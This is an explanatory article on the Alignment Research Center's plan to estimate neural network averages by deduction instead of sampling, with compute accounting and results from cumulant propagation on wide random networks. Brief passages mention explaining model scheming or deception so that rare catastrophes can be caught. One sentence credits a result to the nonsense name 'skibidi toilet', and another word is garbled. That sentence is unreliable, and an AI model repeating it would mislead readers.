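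Plain Monte Carlo sampling uses no knowledge of the network. More sophisticated samplers use some knowledge to reduce the variance of each run. We can compare samplers by multiplying the variance of a run by the compute it uses, since a sampler that halves the variance but doubles the compute per run is no more accurate for the same total compute.

Importance sampling, which did best in Wu and Hilton's tests on rare outputs, uses knowledge of which inputs matter most. Suppose an output has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and we can draw inputs so that it occurs half the time and count each occurrence as 2 × 10⁻⁶. The average is still 10⁻⁶, but the variance of one run falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², so one run gives the same accuracy as a million plain ones. This also makes it harder for a worthless estimate to pass the comparison. An answer of "zero" does at least as well as plain sampling with up to a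 million runs, but worse than this importance sampler with two.

The hard part of importance sampling is finding the inputs that matter. Schuurmans's *Greedy importance sampling* describes a method that searches for them and still gives unbiased estimates. Importance sampling can also help when the goal isn't to estimate how often a rare event happens. QuantEcon's *Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process* considers a quantity that has an average of exactly 1 and a distribution with a very long tail. Plain sampling estimates this average poorly, and importance sampling is more efficient.

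Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling exploits smoothness by spreading points evenly, so that none are wasted on regions that other points already cover. To estimate the average of x² between 0 and 1, we can divide the interval into 100 equal parts and use their midpoints. The error is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, and random sampling would typically need more than a billion points to match it. Covering a space evenly is much harder in high dimensions, since a grid with only two points along each of 256 axes has 2²⁵⁶ points. On random MLPs, Wu and colleagues gained far less from using Sobol points.

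Some samplers also exploit symmetries of the network. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so one can calculate the effect of the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. skibidi toilet reports that doing this and pairing each input with its negative made each run worth 1.45 plain runs.

Control variates use a simple approximation of the network, so sampling is needed only to estimate the difference between the two. If their outputs have correlation ρ and the approximation is scaled optimally, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value. Each run is then worth about 5 ordinary runs at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. A good approximation is already a partial explanation of the network, as it was for the circuit with the shared input.

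Aickly chosen baseline can also show where an estimator's advantage comes from. In tests on rare events, Wu and colleagues included a hybrid that uses sampling to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant just before the network's last step, then carries them through that step analytically. Their own method handles the last step in the same way but deduces the three statistics instead of sampling them, so any difference in accuracy must come from how each method obtains them.

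### Treating a sampler as a network

One objection to ARC's criterion is that plain Monte Carlo is a weak baseline. If a mechanistic estimate beats it by a factor of 5, a control variate with a correlation of 0.9 might do just as well. The advantage may then come from knowing the network's structure, whether or not the method also samples. The analysis behind a mechanistic estimate could instead improve a sampler, for example by identifying which inputs to draw more often.

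ARC replies that a sophisticated sampler outperforms a plain one only by exploiting structure, and that a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure. Its argument treats the sampler as a network. Let M′ be a program that takes random bits as input, uses them to run the sampler on the original network M, and outputs the sampler's estimate. If the sampler is unbiased, M′ has the same average output as M, and the variance of one run of M′ is the sampler's MSE. The matching sampling principle applies to every architecture, including M′. With ε = 1, it implies that some mechanistic estimate has a squared error no larger than the sampler's and takes at most a constant multiple of the sampler's time.

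The argument is sound, but the estimate needs an explanation of M′, and an explanation of M may not be enough. For the importance sampler in the example above, the explanation must include whatever the sampler's designer knew about which inputs produce the rare output. If the sampler uses a second trained network to choose its inputs, that network's weights also become parameters of M′, and the explanation must cover both networks. The principle allows for this because the permitted length grows with the number of parameters, but it is only a claim that the explanation exists.

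The principle also lets the estimator depend on the architecture. Each sampler defines a different M′, so each may require its own estimator and explanation. The argument therefore provides a competing estimate for each sampler, but not one estimate that beats every sampler. A universal estimator for Turing machines would remove the need for separate estimators, though not for separate explanations.

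Varying a sampler's budget also changes M′, the same gap that appeared in the version of the principle without ε. This is why the Alignment Research Center claims only that its reply to the objection "almost follows" from the principle.

The constant factor in the principle's time limit matters more here than it does against plain sampling. An estimator that gains a factor of 1,000 over plain sampling is still better after losing a factor of 20 to the constant. But the advantage of one sampler over another is often less than a factor of 10, so the constant alone could determine which method is better at equal compute.

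Many practical samplers are slightly biased, so the average of M′ is not exactly the average of M. This is a small problem. If a sampler has bias b and variance v, its MSE is b² + v. A mechanistic estimate that is typically within √v of the average of M′ is typically within √v + |b| of the average of M, so its squared error is typically at most 2(b² + v), twice the sampler's MSE.

A more serious problem is that an estimate can be mechanistic for M′ without being mechanistic for M. Suppose the sampler always uses the same 1,000 pseudorandom inputs. M′ then has no random input left, and once an explanation includes this fact, we can legitimately deduce the average of M′ by running it once. But that run only samples M on 1,000 inputs, so the estimate matches the sampler because it is the same computation, and it doesn't explain why M has the average it has. If the sampler is unbiased, we can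 at least prove that M and M′ have the same average, so a real deduction about M′ is also one about M.

The argument also can't justify a weak baseline in an experiment, because it assumes the principle the experiment is supposed to test. Plain Monte Carlo is a good unit of measurement, since its error follows an exact formula and it uses no knowledge of the network. Quasi-Monte Carlo also uses no knowledge of the particular network, so an explanation should have to beat it before we credit the explanation with insight. Beating importance sampling or a good control variate is a harder test, because those methods may already contain part of the explanation. Someone who only wants the most accurate estimate should compare the explanation with the best available sampler and spend equal effort tuning both.

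## Counting the cost of finding the explanation

Every comparison so far counts only the compute used after the estimator has its explanation. Sampling needs no explanation, so leaving out the compute used to find one may be unfair. There are three ways to account for this compute. The main matching sampling principle leaves it out and limits only the explanation's length. The train-and-explain version allows a search whose compute is proportional to that of training. The strictest method adds all the compute used in the search to the compute used for the estimate.

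Suppose a network is trained on 10 million examples. Learning from one example takes a forward pass and a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight and uses about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about as much compute as 30 million forward passes. Suppose also that finding an explanation takes the same amount of compute, and that an estimate based on it then takes 100 passes and is as accurate as one from 10,000 random samples.

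| Accounting | Charged to one estimate | Compared with 10,000 sampled runs |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is free | 100 passes | 100 times cheaper |
| Training pays for the search | 100 passes | 100 times cheaper, but training costs twice as much |
| The estimate pays for the search | 30,000,100 passes | 3,000 times more expensive |

Whether to count the compute spent finding an explanation depends on what one wants to know. It can be left out when the question is whether a network's behaviour has a reason at all, because that doesn't depend on how hard the reason is to find. A developer planning to use such estimates on new models needs to know how much compute the search adds to training. Someone who needs a single average, only once, should count all the compute used to find the explanation as part of the estimate, and will nearly always be better off sampling.

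### The train-and-explain version

The Alignment Research Center concedes that its main statement is "not very useful" on its face, because it doesn't specify how to find π. The train-and-explain version addresses this with two algorithms, Train and Explain, that start from the same random seed s. The seed fixes the initial weights and the random choice of data at each training step. Train(s) outputs the trained parameters θ, and Explain(s) outputs the explanation π.

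The claim is that every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for every algorithm Train, there is an algorithm Explain with Time(Explain) ≤ O(Time(Train)) for which three things hold at every ε:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²).
2. E_{c,s}[(G(Train(s), Explain(s), c, ε) − E_x[M(Train(s), c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M(Train(s), c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

Because Explain receives the seed, it can follow the whole of training and doesn't have to work backwards from the finished weights. ARC pictures Explain running in parallel with Train, so that whenever training adds structure to θ, Explain adds a description of that structure to π. Following training is also ARC's answer to the possibility that the weights are too scrambled for any efficient analysis to decipher. A researcher at ARC writes that monitoring training is necessary for probes that hold up against an adversary.

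Explain can't write a longer π than its running time allows, and G has to read π within its own time limit, which at ε = 1 is a constant multiple of one forward pass. This version sets no separate limit on the length of π.

The error condition now averages over seeds as well as contexts, so it also allows G to fail on a few training runs, such as one that produced a hidden mechanism that Explain missed.

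The main principle is the special case where neither algorithm has a compute limit, so Train can pick the worst possible θ and Explain can pick the most helpful π. The random half-spaces are the other extreme. Train only returns random vectors, so Explain has no time to do anything interesting and π can be empty. Between these extremes, ARC expects that for any time or memory limit on Train, some Explain can do its job within the same limit.

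### Doubling the cost of training

Researchers call the extra resources needed to make an AI system safe its alignment tax. If finding π takes as long as finding θ, the tax is 100%, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers small if it avoids catastrophe. That judgment depends on what the explanation is for. A developer wouldn't double the compute used for training just to learn a model's accuracy, which a few thousand runs can measure. But ARC wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare to sample, and to train against that estimate. Without the explanation, it would have no estimate to use.

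Still, the 100% figure is only an example, because the O(...) in the statement allows any constant. An Explain that took ten times as long as Train would satisfy it, and running both would take eleven times as long as training alone. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi describes a budget set as a percentage of training compute, which ARC hoped would be small enough to be practical. A developer could find even a doubling of compute hard to accept if its competitors don't double theirs.

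In the long run, it matters more how the compute needed to find an explanation grows with network size. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by Paul Christiano, ARC's position is that it is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. A search that takes twice as much compute as training at every size might be worthwhile, but one whose compute grows as the square of training's would soon become impractical, even if it took little compute on small networks.

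### Breaking even

An explanation that takes too much compute to find for one estimate may be worth finding if it can be used for many. Suppose finding it takes 10⁶ forward passes and using it takes 100 passes per question, while sampling takes 10⁴ passes per question. After k questions, the explanation has taken 10⁶ + 100k passes in total and sampling has taken 10⁴k. The explanation saves 9,900 passes per question, so its total is lower from the 102nd question onward.

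An explanation that takes compute C to find saves compute overall once the number of questions exceeds C/(S − Q), where S is the compute for a sampled answer and Q the compute for a deduced one. For the network whose explanation took 30 million passes to find, that happens at the 3,031st question. The gain, which is sampling's total compute divided by the explanation's, can never exceed S/Q, which is 100 here, and approaches it only when the questions far outnumber the break-even point. If the explanation took 10⁶ passes to find, answering 1,000 questions brings its total to 1.1 million passes, compared with 10 million for sampling, a gain of about 9.

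Each deduced answer may also take more compute than it appears to. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC says that one explanation with about as many parameters as the network should be enough for typical questions, but that a very specific question of n bits may need another n bits of advice. Specifying one prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16,000 bits, so a question about that prompt may need another 16,000 bits of advice. That is tiny compared with a trillion parameters, but someone has to find the right advice, and the compute for that search belongs in Q.

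### When sampled runs can be reused

The break-even calculation assumes that sampling starts afresh for each question, but the same samples can often be reused. Someone who runs a classifier on 10,000 random images and stores the outputs can use them to estimate its accuracy, its average loss, how often it outputs "cat" and any number of other averages over the same images. The total stays at 10⁴ passes, so an explanation that takes the compute of 10⁶ passes to find never breaks even. In Wu and Hilton's experiment, too, plain sampling could use one set of runs for all 256 tokens.

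This objection defeats the break-even argument whenever the questions share their inputs. The advantage of an explanation can survive in three situations.

**New contexts.** If the context c is the first half of a prompt, we generally learn little about what the network does after one first half from runs that begin with another. Sampling therefore needs 10⁴ new runs for each context, and the explanation takes less total compute from the 102nd context onward, even counting the compute used to find it. This case applies to the formal statement, which tests explanations on random contexts. If similar contexts lead to similar behaviour, a sampler may still need fewer runs, because it can pool runs from those contexts.

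**New input distributions.** One can sometimes reuse old runs for a new distribution by giving more weight to inputs that have become more likely. Suppose an input consists of 100 independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.5 in the original runs. If the probability rises to 0.6, the usual formula divides the effective number of runs by 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, so 10,000 old runs give about as much precision as 200 new ones. If it rises to 0.7, the divisor is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million, and the old runs are useless. An explanation can carry over to the new inputs, but only if it describes structure that still matters there.

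The new distribution may be known only through examples. A researcher at ARC considers inputs from a Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. One can estimate the mean from the examples and then deduce the network's average output from the fitted Gaussian. The error still falls in proportion to the number of examples, but it starts lower. If the true mean is 0, the variance is 1, and the output is 1 when the input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, plain averaging needs nearly 70 times as many examples to be as accurate. This gain depends entirely on the inputs being Gaussian.

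Ten thousand stored runs will almost certainly contain no instance of an event with probability 10⁻⁹. Estimating that probability to within about 10% by plain sampling takes 10¹¹ runs. An equally accurate explanation that takes 10⁶ passes to find would use less compute even if it were used only for this event, although the 10¹¹ runs could also be used for other events. The fair comparison is with importance sampling, which might need far fewer runs but generally needs new ones for each event.

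ARC's training scheme has all of these difficulties, because both the model and the inputs change at every step. Stored runs come from earlier versions of the model, so they go out of date. An explanation does too, but if Explain works alongside Train, the compute needed to update it is already counted in the tax.

### Costs outside the formal statements

The inequality in the train-and-explain version includes the compute used to run Explain but not the effort of inventing it. As written, the statement also doesn't limit the length of Explain's program, which could be a gigantic table that lists a good π for every seed. Looking up an entry would take less time than training, so the train-and-explain version would follow from the main principle without anyone having learned how to find an explanation. But ARC clearly means an algorithm that people could write and run.

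Designing G also takes work that a count of FLOPs leaves out. G comes before θ in the statement, so one design serves every network with the same architecture, and the work per network falls as people use G on more networks. Sampling works on any architecture without this design work. ARC's researchers have spent years on estimators for a few kinds of random function.

Finding some explanations would take human labour. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC considers predicting how often one chess program beats another. If the programs are neural networks, gradient descent would learn the explanations. If people wrote a program by hand, they would also need to write its explanation by hand. ARC conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the program, which is the train-and-explain idea applied to programmers' hours instead of compute.

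Labour could become easier to count. *Returning to ARC* reports that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work. The compute those models use is measurable, so one could in principle add it to the compute used by the estimators they help design.

Tuning constants in advance also uses compute that is easy to overlook. Wu and Hilton fitted three numbers for each method using true probabilities that had taken billions of runs to measure. Suppose that tuning an estimator requires reference values for 10 networks, at a billion runs each. If the tuned estimator saves about 10⁴ runs per estimate, it has to make about a million estimates to save as much compute as the tuning used. A neural network trained in advance to predict averages is the extreme case, since all of its parameters are tuned constants.

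It is reasonable to ignore the compute used to tune the constants when they apply to a whole class of networks and many people will use them, but not when someone tuned them on the networks in the test, because the constants may then encode the answers. For a fair experiment, researchers therefore need to report the tuning compute separately and test the estimator on new networks.

### Whether the estimator must check the explanation

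Neither version of the principle requires G to verify what π asserts, so a false explanation could lead G to any estimate. The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons for allowing unverified explanations.

The train-and-explain version already guarantees accuracy on average over seeds. If Explain produced false explanations often enough to matter, the error condition would fail. G can therefore use π without checking it because of how π was produced, much as a person can use a table of logarithms without recalculating it.

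The other reason is that some true and necessary claims have no short verification, such as the claim that θ is the unlucky result of a search. Explain can track the search as Train runs it and output this claim, but G can't verify the claim from θ alone. ARC's example is a random oracle, an M that behaves as a new random function for each θ.

The compute needed for checking can be worked out for a small oracle. Suppose x has 30 bits, giving about 1.07 billion inputs, each output is a fair coin flip, and θ has 1,000 bits. For a typical θ, the average output differs from 1/2 by about 0.000015. For the most extreme of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ choices of θ, it differs by about 0.00057, or about 37 times as much.

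Suppose π may include the fact that M is a random oracle but not that θ is unlucky. G's best default is then 1/2, and it can improve on this only by running some inputs and counting each of the rest as 1/2. Up to about 775,000 runs, sampling is no more accurate than the default. With 1.74 million runs, the typical sampling error is 0.00038, two thirds of the default's error. To match that, G has to run a third of all the inputs, or about 358 million, which is 205 times as many as sampling needs.

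That ratio grows in proportion to the length of θ, which is why ARC's version with verifiable explanations allows G |θ| times as long. For a network with a billion parameters, the extra factor is at least a billion, because the example allows a perfect search through every θ. A search that tried K random functions would find an extreme only about √(2 ln K) standard deviations from the mean, so even 10³⁰ attempts would require a factor of around 140. But gradient descent doesn't draw random functions, so this smaller figure may not apply to real training.

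Allowing unverified claims seems to conflict with the idea that π describes only structure. ARC's refined rule is for π to leave out accidental randomness but include any oddity that training caused. In the circuit where 49% of 1,024 outputs happened to be 1, π would include that figure only if someone had searched for a circuit with it.

This defence works only when the developer runs Explain and has reason to trust it. Anyone else could just write into the explanation that catastrophes never happen. Sampling a few thousand runs would expose an explanation that is badly wrong about a common behaviour, but not a false claim about an event with probability 10⁻⁹. Explanations would be most valuable for such rare events.

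### Whether the search is feasible

ARC has long regarded the search for explanations as its weak point. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, written for an earlier version of the plan, calls finding explanations a natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there is no simple intuitive story for why it should be tractable. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds to the "much riskier" bet that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it in the first place.

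His argument for the riskier bet comes from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, so perhaps it could also find their explanations. The analogy has a weakness, because mathematicians often needed far longer to explain a pattern than to notice it, while Explain has to keep pace with Train.

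Some patterns also remain unexplained. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* mentions the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table of 1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to hold that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. If such an explanation exists, noticing the pattern was much easier than explaining it.

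Matolcsi's main objection is that the search could spend its limited compute on connections the model never learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately, so a search that rewarded such connections might spend its compute rediscovering Newton's theory. Matolcsi concludes that the search could take arbitrarily more compute than training, and might run out of compute before it reached the parts of the model that matter for deception.

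Directing the search towards those parts is difficult too. One idea was to join the model to a catastrophe detector and explain only why the detector rarely outputs 1. The search would work backwards from the detector to the relevant parts of the model, but Matolcsi knew of no actual plan for this.

A commenter replied that ordinary training faces the same problem and solves it. A language model memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack" but learns a general rule for falling fruit, though nobody tells it which approach to use for each. Gradient descent makes such choices by reducing the loss, and a suitable loss for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training rewards whatever improves performance, but the explanation would have to account for a model's scheming even where the scheming doesn't affect performance.

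ARC's 2026 reply to Matolcsi changes the plan so that the search no longer has to choose which behaviours to explain. Explain builds one π over the course of training to capture all the structure the model has learned. π leaves out the endless unstructured details, which G handles by using more compute when a question requires it. The only remaining choice is which facts about the outside world to take as given.

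This answers the worry about priorities, but it increases the demand on compute. The search can no longer stop once it has explained the dangerous parts of a model, because it has to find all the learned structure on a budget proportional to training compute. ARC acknowledges that the change makes its agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to the earlier steps.

Building the explanation alongside training also means starting it when training starts. Developers often train a base model to predict text and then adapt it to particular tasks. Explain would have to start during the text prediction, before anyone knows which behaviours will matter, and its explanation would have to be general enough to adapt later. Matolcsi finds this daunting. He also asks what would happen if a developer kept adapting an old base model that had no explanation. He says ARC might have to ask the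 company to train a new base model from scratch. If the company had kept the seed and the data, it could replay the old training instead, but that would take as much compute as the original run.

Matolcsi gives the ambitious plan a roughly zero chance of success, and recalls that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives about a 10% chance of reaching a goal that includes handling real data and achieving the intended accuracy before AI systems make ARC's work obsolete. None of these estimates is based on a measurement of how much compute it takes to find explanations, because ARC says it can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. If the approach fails, Christiano expects a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

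## Wide random networks, where analysis beats sampling

A network with random weights has no learned structure to describe, so no compute goes into searching for an explanation. The comparison with sampling then involves only the compute used for the estimate. Wu and colleagues showed that deduction beats sampling at equal compute when the network is wide enough and not too deep. They proved this for one class of networks and showed it experimentally for another.

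The networks studied are MLPs with L hidden layers, and every layer has n entries, including the input and output. Each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training that keeps activations roughly the same size from layer to layer. Each hidden neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The estimator receives the weights of one network and must estimate the network's mean output over inputs whose entries are independent standard Gaussians.

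A network's mean output depends on its particular weights. Over all random networks, the mean outputs average to zero by symmetry, so an estimator that ignores the weights can do no better than guess zero. For a wide network with one hidden layer, that guess is about as accurate as an estimate from two random samples. Most theory of wide networks is instead about how the output on a fixed input varies over random weights.

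### From one neuron to two layers

Let Z be a standard Gaussian input to a single ReLU neuron. The neuron's mean output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Its output variance is about 0.341, so the average of N random draws is typically off by √(0.341/N). Reducing this error to 1% of the mean takes about 21,400 draws, whereas the formula gives the exact mean in a few operations.

The formula is also exact for a network with one hidden layer, because a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian. It is no longer exact at the second hidden layer. A neuron there receives a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, each of which is 0 half the time and therefore far from Gaussian. The outputs also depend on one another, because they come from the same inputs. But the sum has many small terms with random weights, so by the central limit theorem its distribution is close to Gaussian. An estimator can therefore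 start from a Gaussian approximation and correct its errors.

### Carrying means and covariances through the layers

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues use is called cumulant propagation. One of its simplest forms, covariance propagation, keeps a vector μ of means and a matrix Σ of covariances. At the input, μ is zero and Σ is the identity matrix. A layer with weight matrix W first forms weighted sums, and this changes the means and covariances exactly as follows:

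μ ← Wμ and Σ ← WΣWᵀ

The ReLU step treats the sums as Gaussian. For neuron i, let σᵢ² be its variance Σᵢᵢ and let αᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ. Let Φ(α) be the probability that a standard Gaussian is below α, and φ(α) its density at α. The algorithm computes three numbers:

- the mean after ReLU, aᵢ = μᵢΦ(αᵢ) + σᵢφ(αᵢ)
- the mean square after ReLU, bᵢ = (μᵢ² + σᵢ²)Φ(αᵢ) + μᵢσᵢφ(αᵢ)
- the probability that the neuron is active, cᵢ = Φ(αᵢ)

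The new mean is aᵢ, the new variance is bᵢ − aᵢ², and the new covariance of two different neurons is cᵢcⱼΣᵢⱼ. The algorithm repeats these steps for each hidden layer and multiplies the last vector of means by the output weights.

In the first hidden layer, a typical neuron receives a sum with mean 0 and variance 2. After ReLU, the neuron's output has mean 0.564, mean square 1 and variance 0.682. At width 256, the covariance of two such sums has a typical magnitude of about 0.125. Each neuron is active half the time, so the algorithm halves this covariance once for each neuron and estimates the covariance after ReLU as 0.125/4, or 0.0313. The exact value is 0.0319, about 2% higher.

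A simpler form, mean propagation, replaces the covariance matrix with the average variance of the layer's neurons and ignores the covariances between them.

Wu and colleagues trace the Gaussian formulas for means and variances to Frey and Hinton in 1999, and the covariance formula to Wright and colleagues in 2024. Their own contribution is to extend the method to statistics of any order and to analyse its error on wide random networks. The analysis also supports using cᵢcⱼΣᵢⱼ as a shortcut, since an exact covariance would barely change the error of the final estimate.

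### Correcting the Gaussian approximation

Covariance propagation can represent only Gaussian distributions, but cumulants can also describe non-Gaussian ones. The first cumulant of a random quantity is its mean, and the second cumulant of two quantities is their covariance. The third cumulant of three quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. The fourth is the average product of four deviations, minus the part that the covariances already account for. In a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants from the third order up are zero, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

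Weighted sums transform cumulants of every order by an exact rule. For the third order, if X is the vector of activations and Z = WX, the rule is

κ₃[Z]ᵢⱼₖ = Σ WᵢₐWⱼᵦW_kc κ₃[X]ₐᵦ_c

where the sum runs over all triples of neurons (a, β, c) in the previous layer. The ReLU step needs an approximation, and Wu and colleagues build it from Hermite polynomials. These begin with 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, and any two of them are uncorrelated when x is a standard Gaussian. Let Y be a Gaussian with the neuron's mean μ and variance σ². The neuron's k-th Hermite coefficient is

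hₖ = E[ReLU(Y) · Heₖ((Y − μ)/σ)]/σᵏ

where Heₖ is the k-th Hermite polynomial, counting from He₀ = 1. The coefficient h₀ is the mean of ReLU(Y), and h₁ is the probability that the neuron is active. With these coefficients, the mean after ReLU is approximately

h₀ + h₃κ₃/6 + h₄κ₄/24

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the neuron's own third and fourth cumulants.

For example, suppose we add four independent numbers, each uniform between −1 and 1, and rescale the sum to have variance 1. The mean of its positive part is 0.4041, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.3989. The rescaled sum has κ₃ = 0 and κ₄ = −0.3, and the coefficient h₄ is −0.399, so the correction κ₄h₄/24 adds 0.0050 and brings the estimate to 0.4039. This removes about 96% of the error using one extra number about the distribution, κ₄.

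The same coefficients give the covariance of two neurons after ReLU. When the sums are Gaussian, it is

h₁(i)h₁(j)Σᵢⱼ + ½h₂(i)h₂(j)Σᵢⱼ² + …

and each later term contains a higher power of Σᵢⱼ. Covariance propagation keeps only the first term. For two different neurons in a wide random network, Σᵢⱼ is typically of order 1/√n, so the later terms are much smaller than the first.

### When the same neuron appears twice

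This argument doesn't hold when i and j are the same neuron, because Σᵢᵢ is a variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. All the terms of the series therefore matter. For a standard Gaussian input, the first terms are 0.250, 0.080, 0 and 0.007, and the full sum is 0.341. Stopping after one term would underestimate the variance by 27% at any width, and the error would carry into every later layer.

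Computing the variance of ReLU(Y) as the mean of its square minus the square of its mean avoids the series, because both means have exact formulas. This is why covariance propagation computes bᵢ separately. The method extends to higher orders by treating the square of a neuron's output as a new quantity. For instance, the third cumulant that involves neuron i twice and neuron j once equals the covariance of i's squared output with j's output, minus twice the product of i's mean and the covariance of i and j. Each covariance now involves two different neurons, so a short series is accurate again. Wu and colleagues call the cumulants of such powers "power cumulants".

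Repeated neurons also affect which cumulants the algorithm can leave out. In the networks covered by the proofs, the average squared size of a cumulant of order r is at most of order 1/nʳ⁻¹, unless every neuron in the cumulant appears an even number of times, in which case the bound is larger by a factor of n. For example, variances stay at a constant size, while squared covariances between different neurons shrink like 1/n.

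Let K be the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks in full. To reduce the mean squared error to order 1/nᴷ, it can drop most cumulants of order K + 1 but not those in which every neuron is repeated. These exist only when K + 1 is even. For K = 3, the algorithm therefore needs some information about fourth-order cumulants, such as the one for neurons i, i, j and j. A single number per layer, a kind of average over all such pairs, is accurate enough. In mean propagation, where K = 1, this number is the average variance.

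### Error and compute at each order

Covariance propagation (K = 2) takes as much compute as running n samples, up to a constant factor. Multiplying the n columns of the matrix Σ by W takes the same arithmetic as passing n inputs through the layer's weights, and the algorithm does two such multiplications per layer, plus some further work. For 4 hidden layers of width 256, the leading terms of Wu and colleagues' FLOP formula come to about 730 forward passes. The squared error is of order 1/n for sampling with n runs and 1/n² for covariance propagation.

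Including higher-order cumulants reduces the error further, but the computing time grows quickly. A table of third-order cumulants has n³ entries, and transforming it takes O(n⁴) time. In general, the basic algorithm takes O(nᴷ⁺¹) time for cumulants up to order K.

Storing the table more compactly saves a factor of n. For K = 3, Wu and colleagues write it as a sum of products of three vectors, which they collect in three matrices A, B and C. Each matrix has n rows and a number of columns proportional to n. Multiplying these matrices by the next layer's weights takes time of order n³, and the algorithm never writes out the full table. This works because new third-order cumulants come mostly from chains of two covariances, as when neuron j is correlated with both i and k, and such chains are easy to write as products of vectors.

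This factorised version gives exactly the same estimates as the basic one, but each layer adds 6n columns that all later layers have to process. Its compute therefore grows with the square of the depth, while the basic version's grows in proportion to depth, so the basic version needs less compute in a deep enough network.

The table gives compute in forward passes and leaves out constant factors.

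| Highest order K | Mean squared error | Basic version | Factorised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | 1 | same as basic |
| 2 | 1/n² | n | same as basic |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n² | n |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n³ | n² |

With factorisation, K = 3 takes the same order of compute as K = 2 but has an error smaller by a factor of n. Sampling with n runs would have an error n² times as large. But the constants are considerably worse, so this comparison is a guide only for very wide networks.

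An augmented version also tracks some parts of the next orders. In the basic algorithm with K of at least 3, this lowers the error by a constant factor without changing the leading term of the compute.

### The two theorems

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. Let ε² be the required order of squared error, averaged over random weights. It may shrink as the width n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. As n grows:

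1. An estimator achieves a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²).
2. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², an estimator achieves the same error in time O(n/ε²).

Sampling takes time of order n²/ε². Deduction therefore matches sampling up to a constant factor under the first theorem and is faster by a factor of n under the second.

The basic version reaches a squared error of order 1/nᴷ in time nᴷ⁺¹, which looks better than the first theorem's bound. The difference arises because K must be a whole number. If the required squared error is n⁻²·⁵, the algorithm needs K = 3, so the basic version takes time n⁴, compared with n⁴·⁵ for sampling. If the required squared error is just below n⁻², the algorithm still needs K = 3 and time n⁴, but sampling also takes only slightly more than n⁴. The first theorem has to cover this case, so it can guarantee only that the algorithm matches sampling's time.

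The factorised version takes time n³ for K = 3, which is within the second theorem's limit of n³·⁵ in the first case and just over n³ in the second. The limit doesn't hold when larger errors are allowed. For example, when ε² is n⁻¹·⁵, the algorithm needs K = 2 and time n³, but n/ε² is only n²·⁵. The second theorem therefore requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n².

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. The estimator starts with the exact cumulants of the Gaussian input, so its initial error is zero. Wu and colleagues show that if the squared errors in the cumulants are of order 1/nᴷ at one layer, they remain of that order at the next. Each layer may multiply the error by a constant that doesn't depend on n. With a fixed number of layers, these constants don't change the order of the error, but the theorems don't cover networks whose depth grows with their width.

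The theorems also require the activation functions to be polynomials, a more awkward condition because it excludes the ReLU networks in the main experiments. A polynomial has a finite Hermite series, but the series for ReLU is infinite, and Wu and colleagues don't expect it to converge at a fixed width. They do expect that stopping after a fixed number of terms gives an error that shrinks at the right rate as the width grows. They outline a possible proof but haven't completed it.

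The theorems also do not prove the matching sampling principle, which covers every tolerance. Even for random weights, nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling as the tolerance shrinks while the width stays fixed.

### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested whether the algorithm beats sampling at realistic widths, since a theorem about large n doesn't establish this. They used ReLU networks with widths from 16 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, with K from 1 to 4. They measured mean squared error against FLOPs, using the counting rules described earlier.

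At width 256, the factorised versions beat plain sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they do worse than sampling once K reaches 4. The factor of n = 256 in the second theorem is smaller than the advantage with 2 hidden layers but larger than the advantage with 4, so the constants that the theorem omits clearly matter. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that with 4 hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute.

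The error also falls with width as predicted. With 4 hidden layers, it closely follows 1/nᴷ once n is large. This is useful evidence because the proof doesn't cover ReLU. The results for GELU and tanh activations were similar. The Hermite coefficients of these two functions have no convenient exact formulas, so Wu and colleagues computed them by quadrature with 100 fixed points. They acknowledge that this is arguably a form of sampling, though it samples only a function of one variable, not the network.

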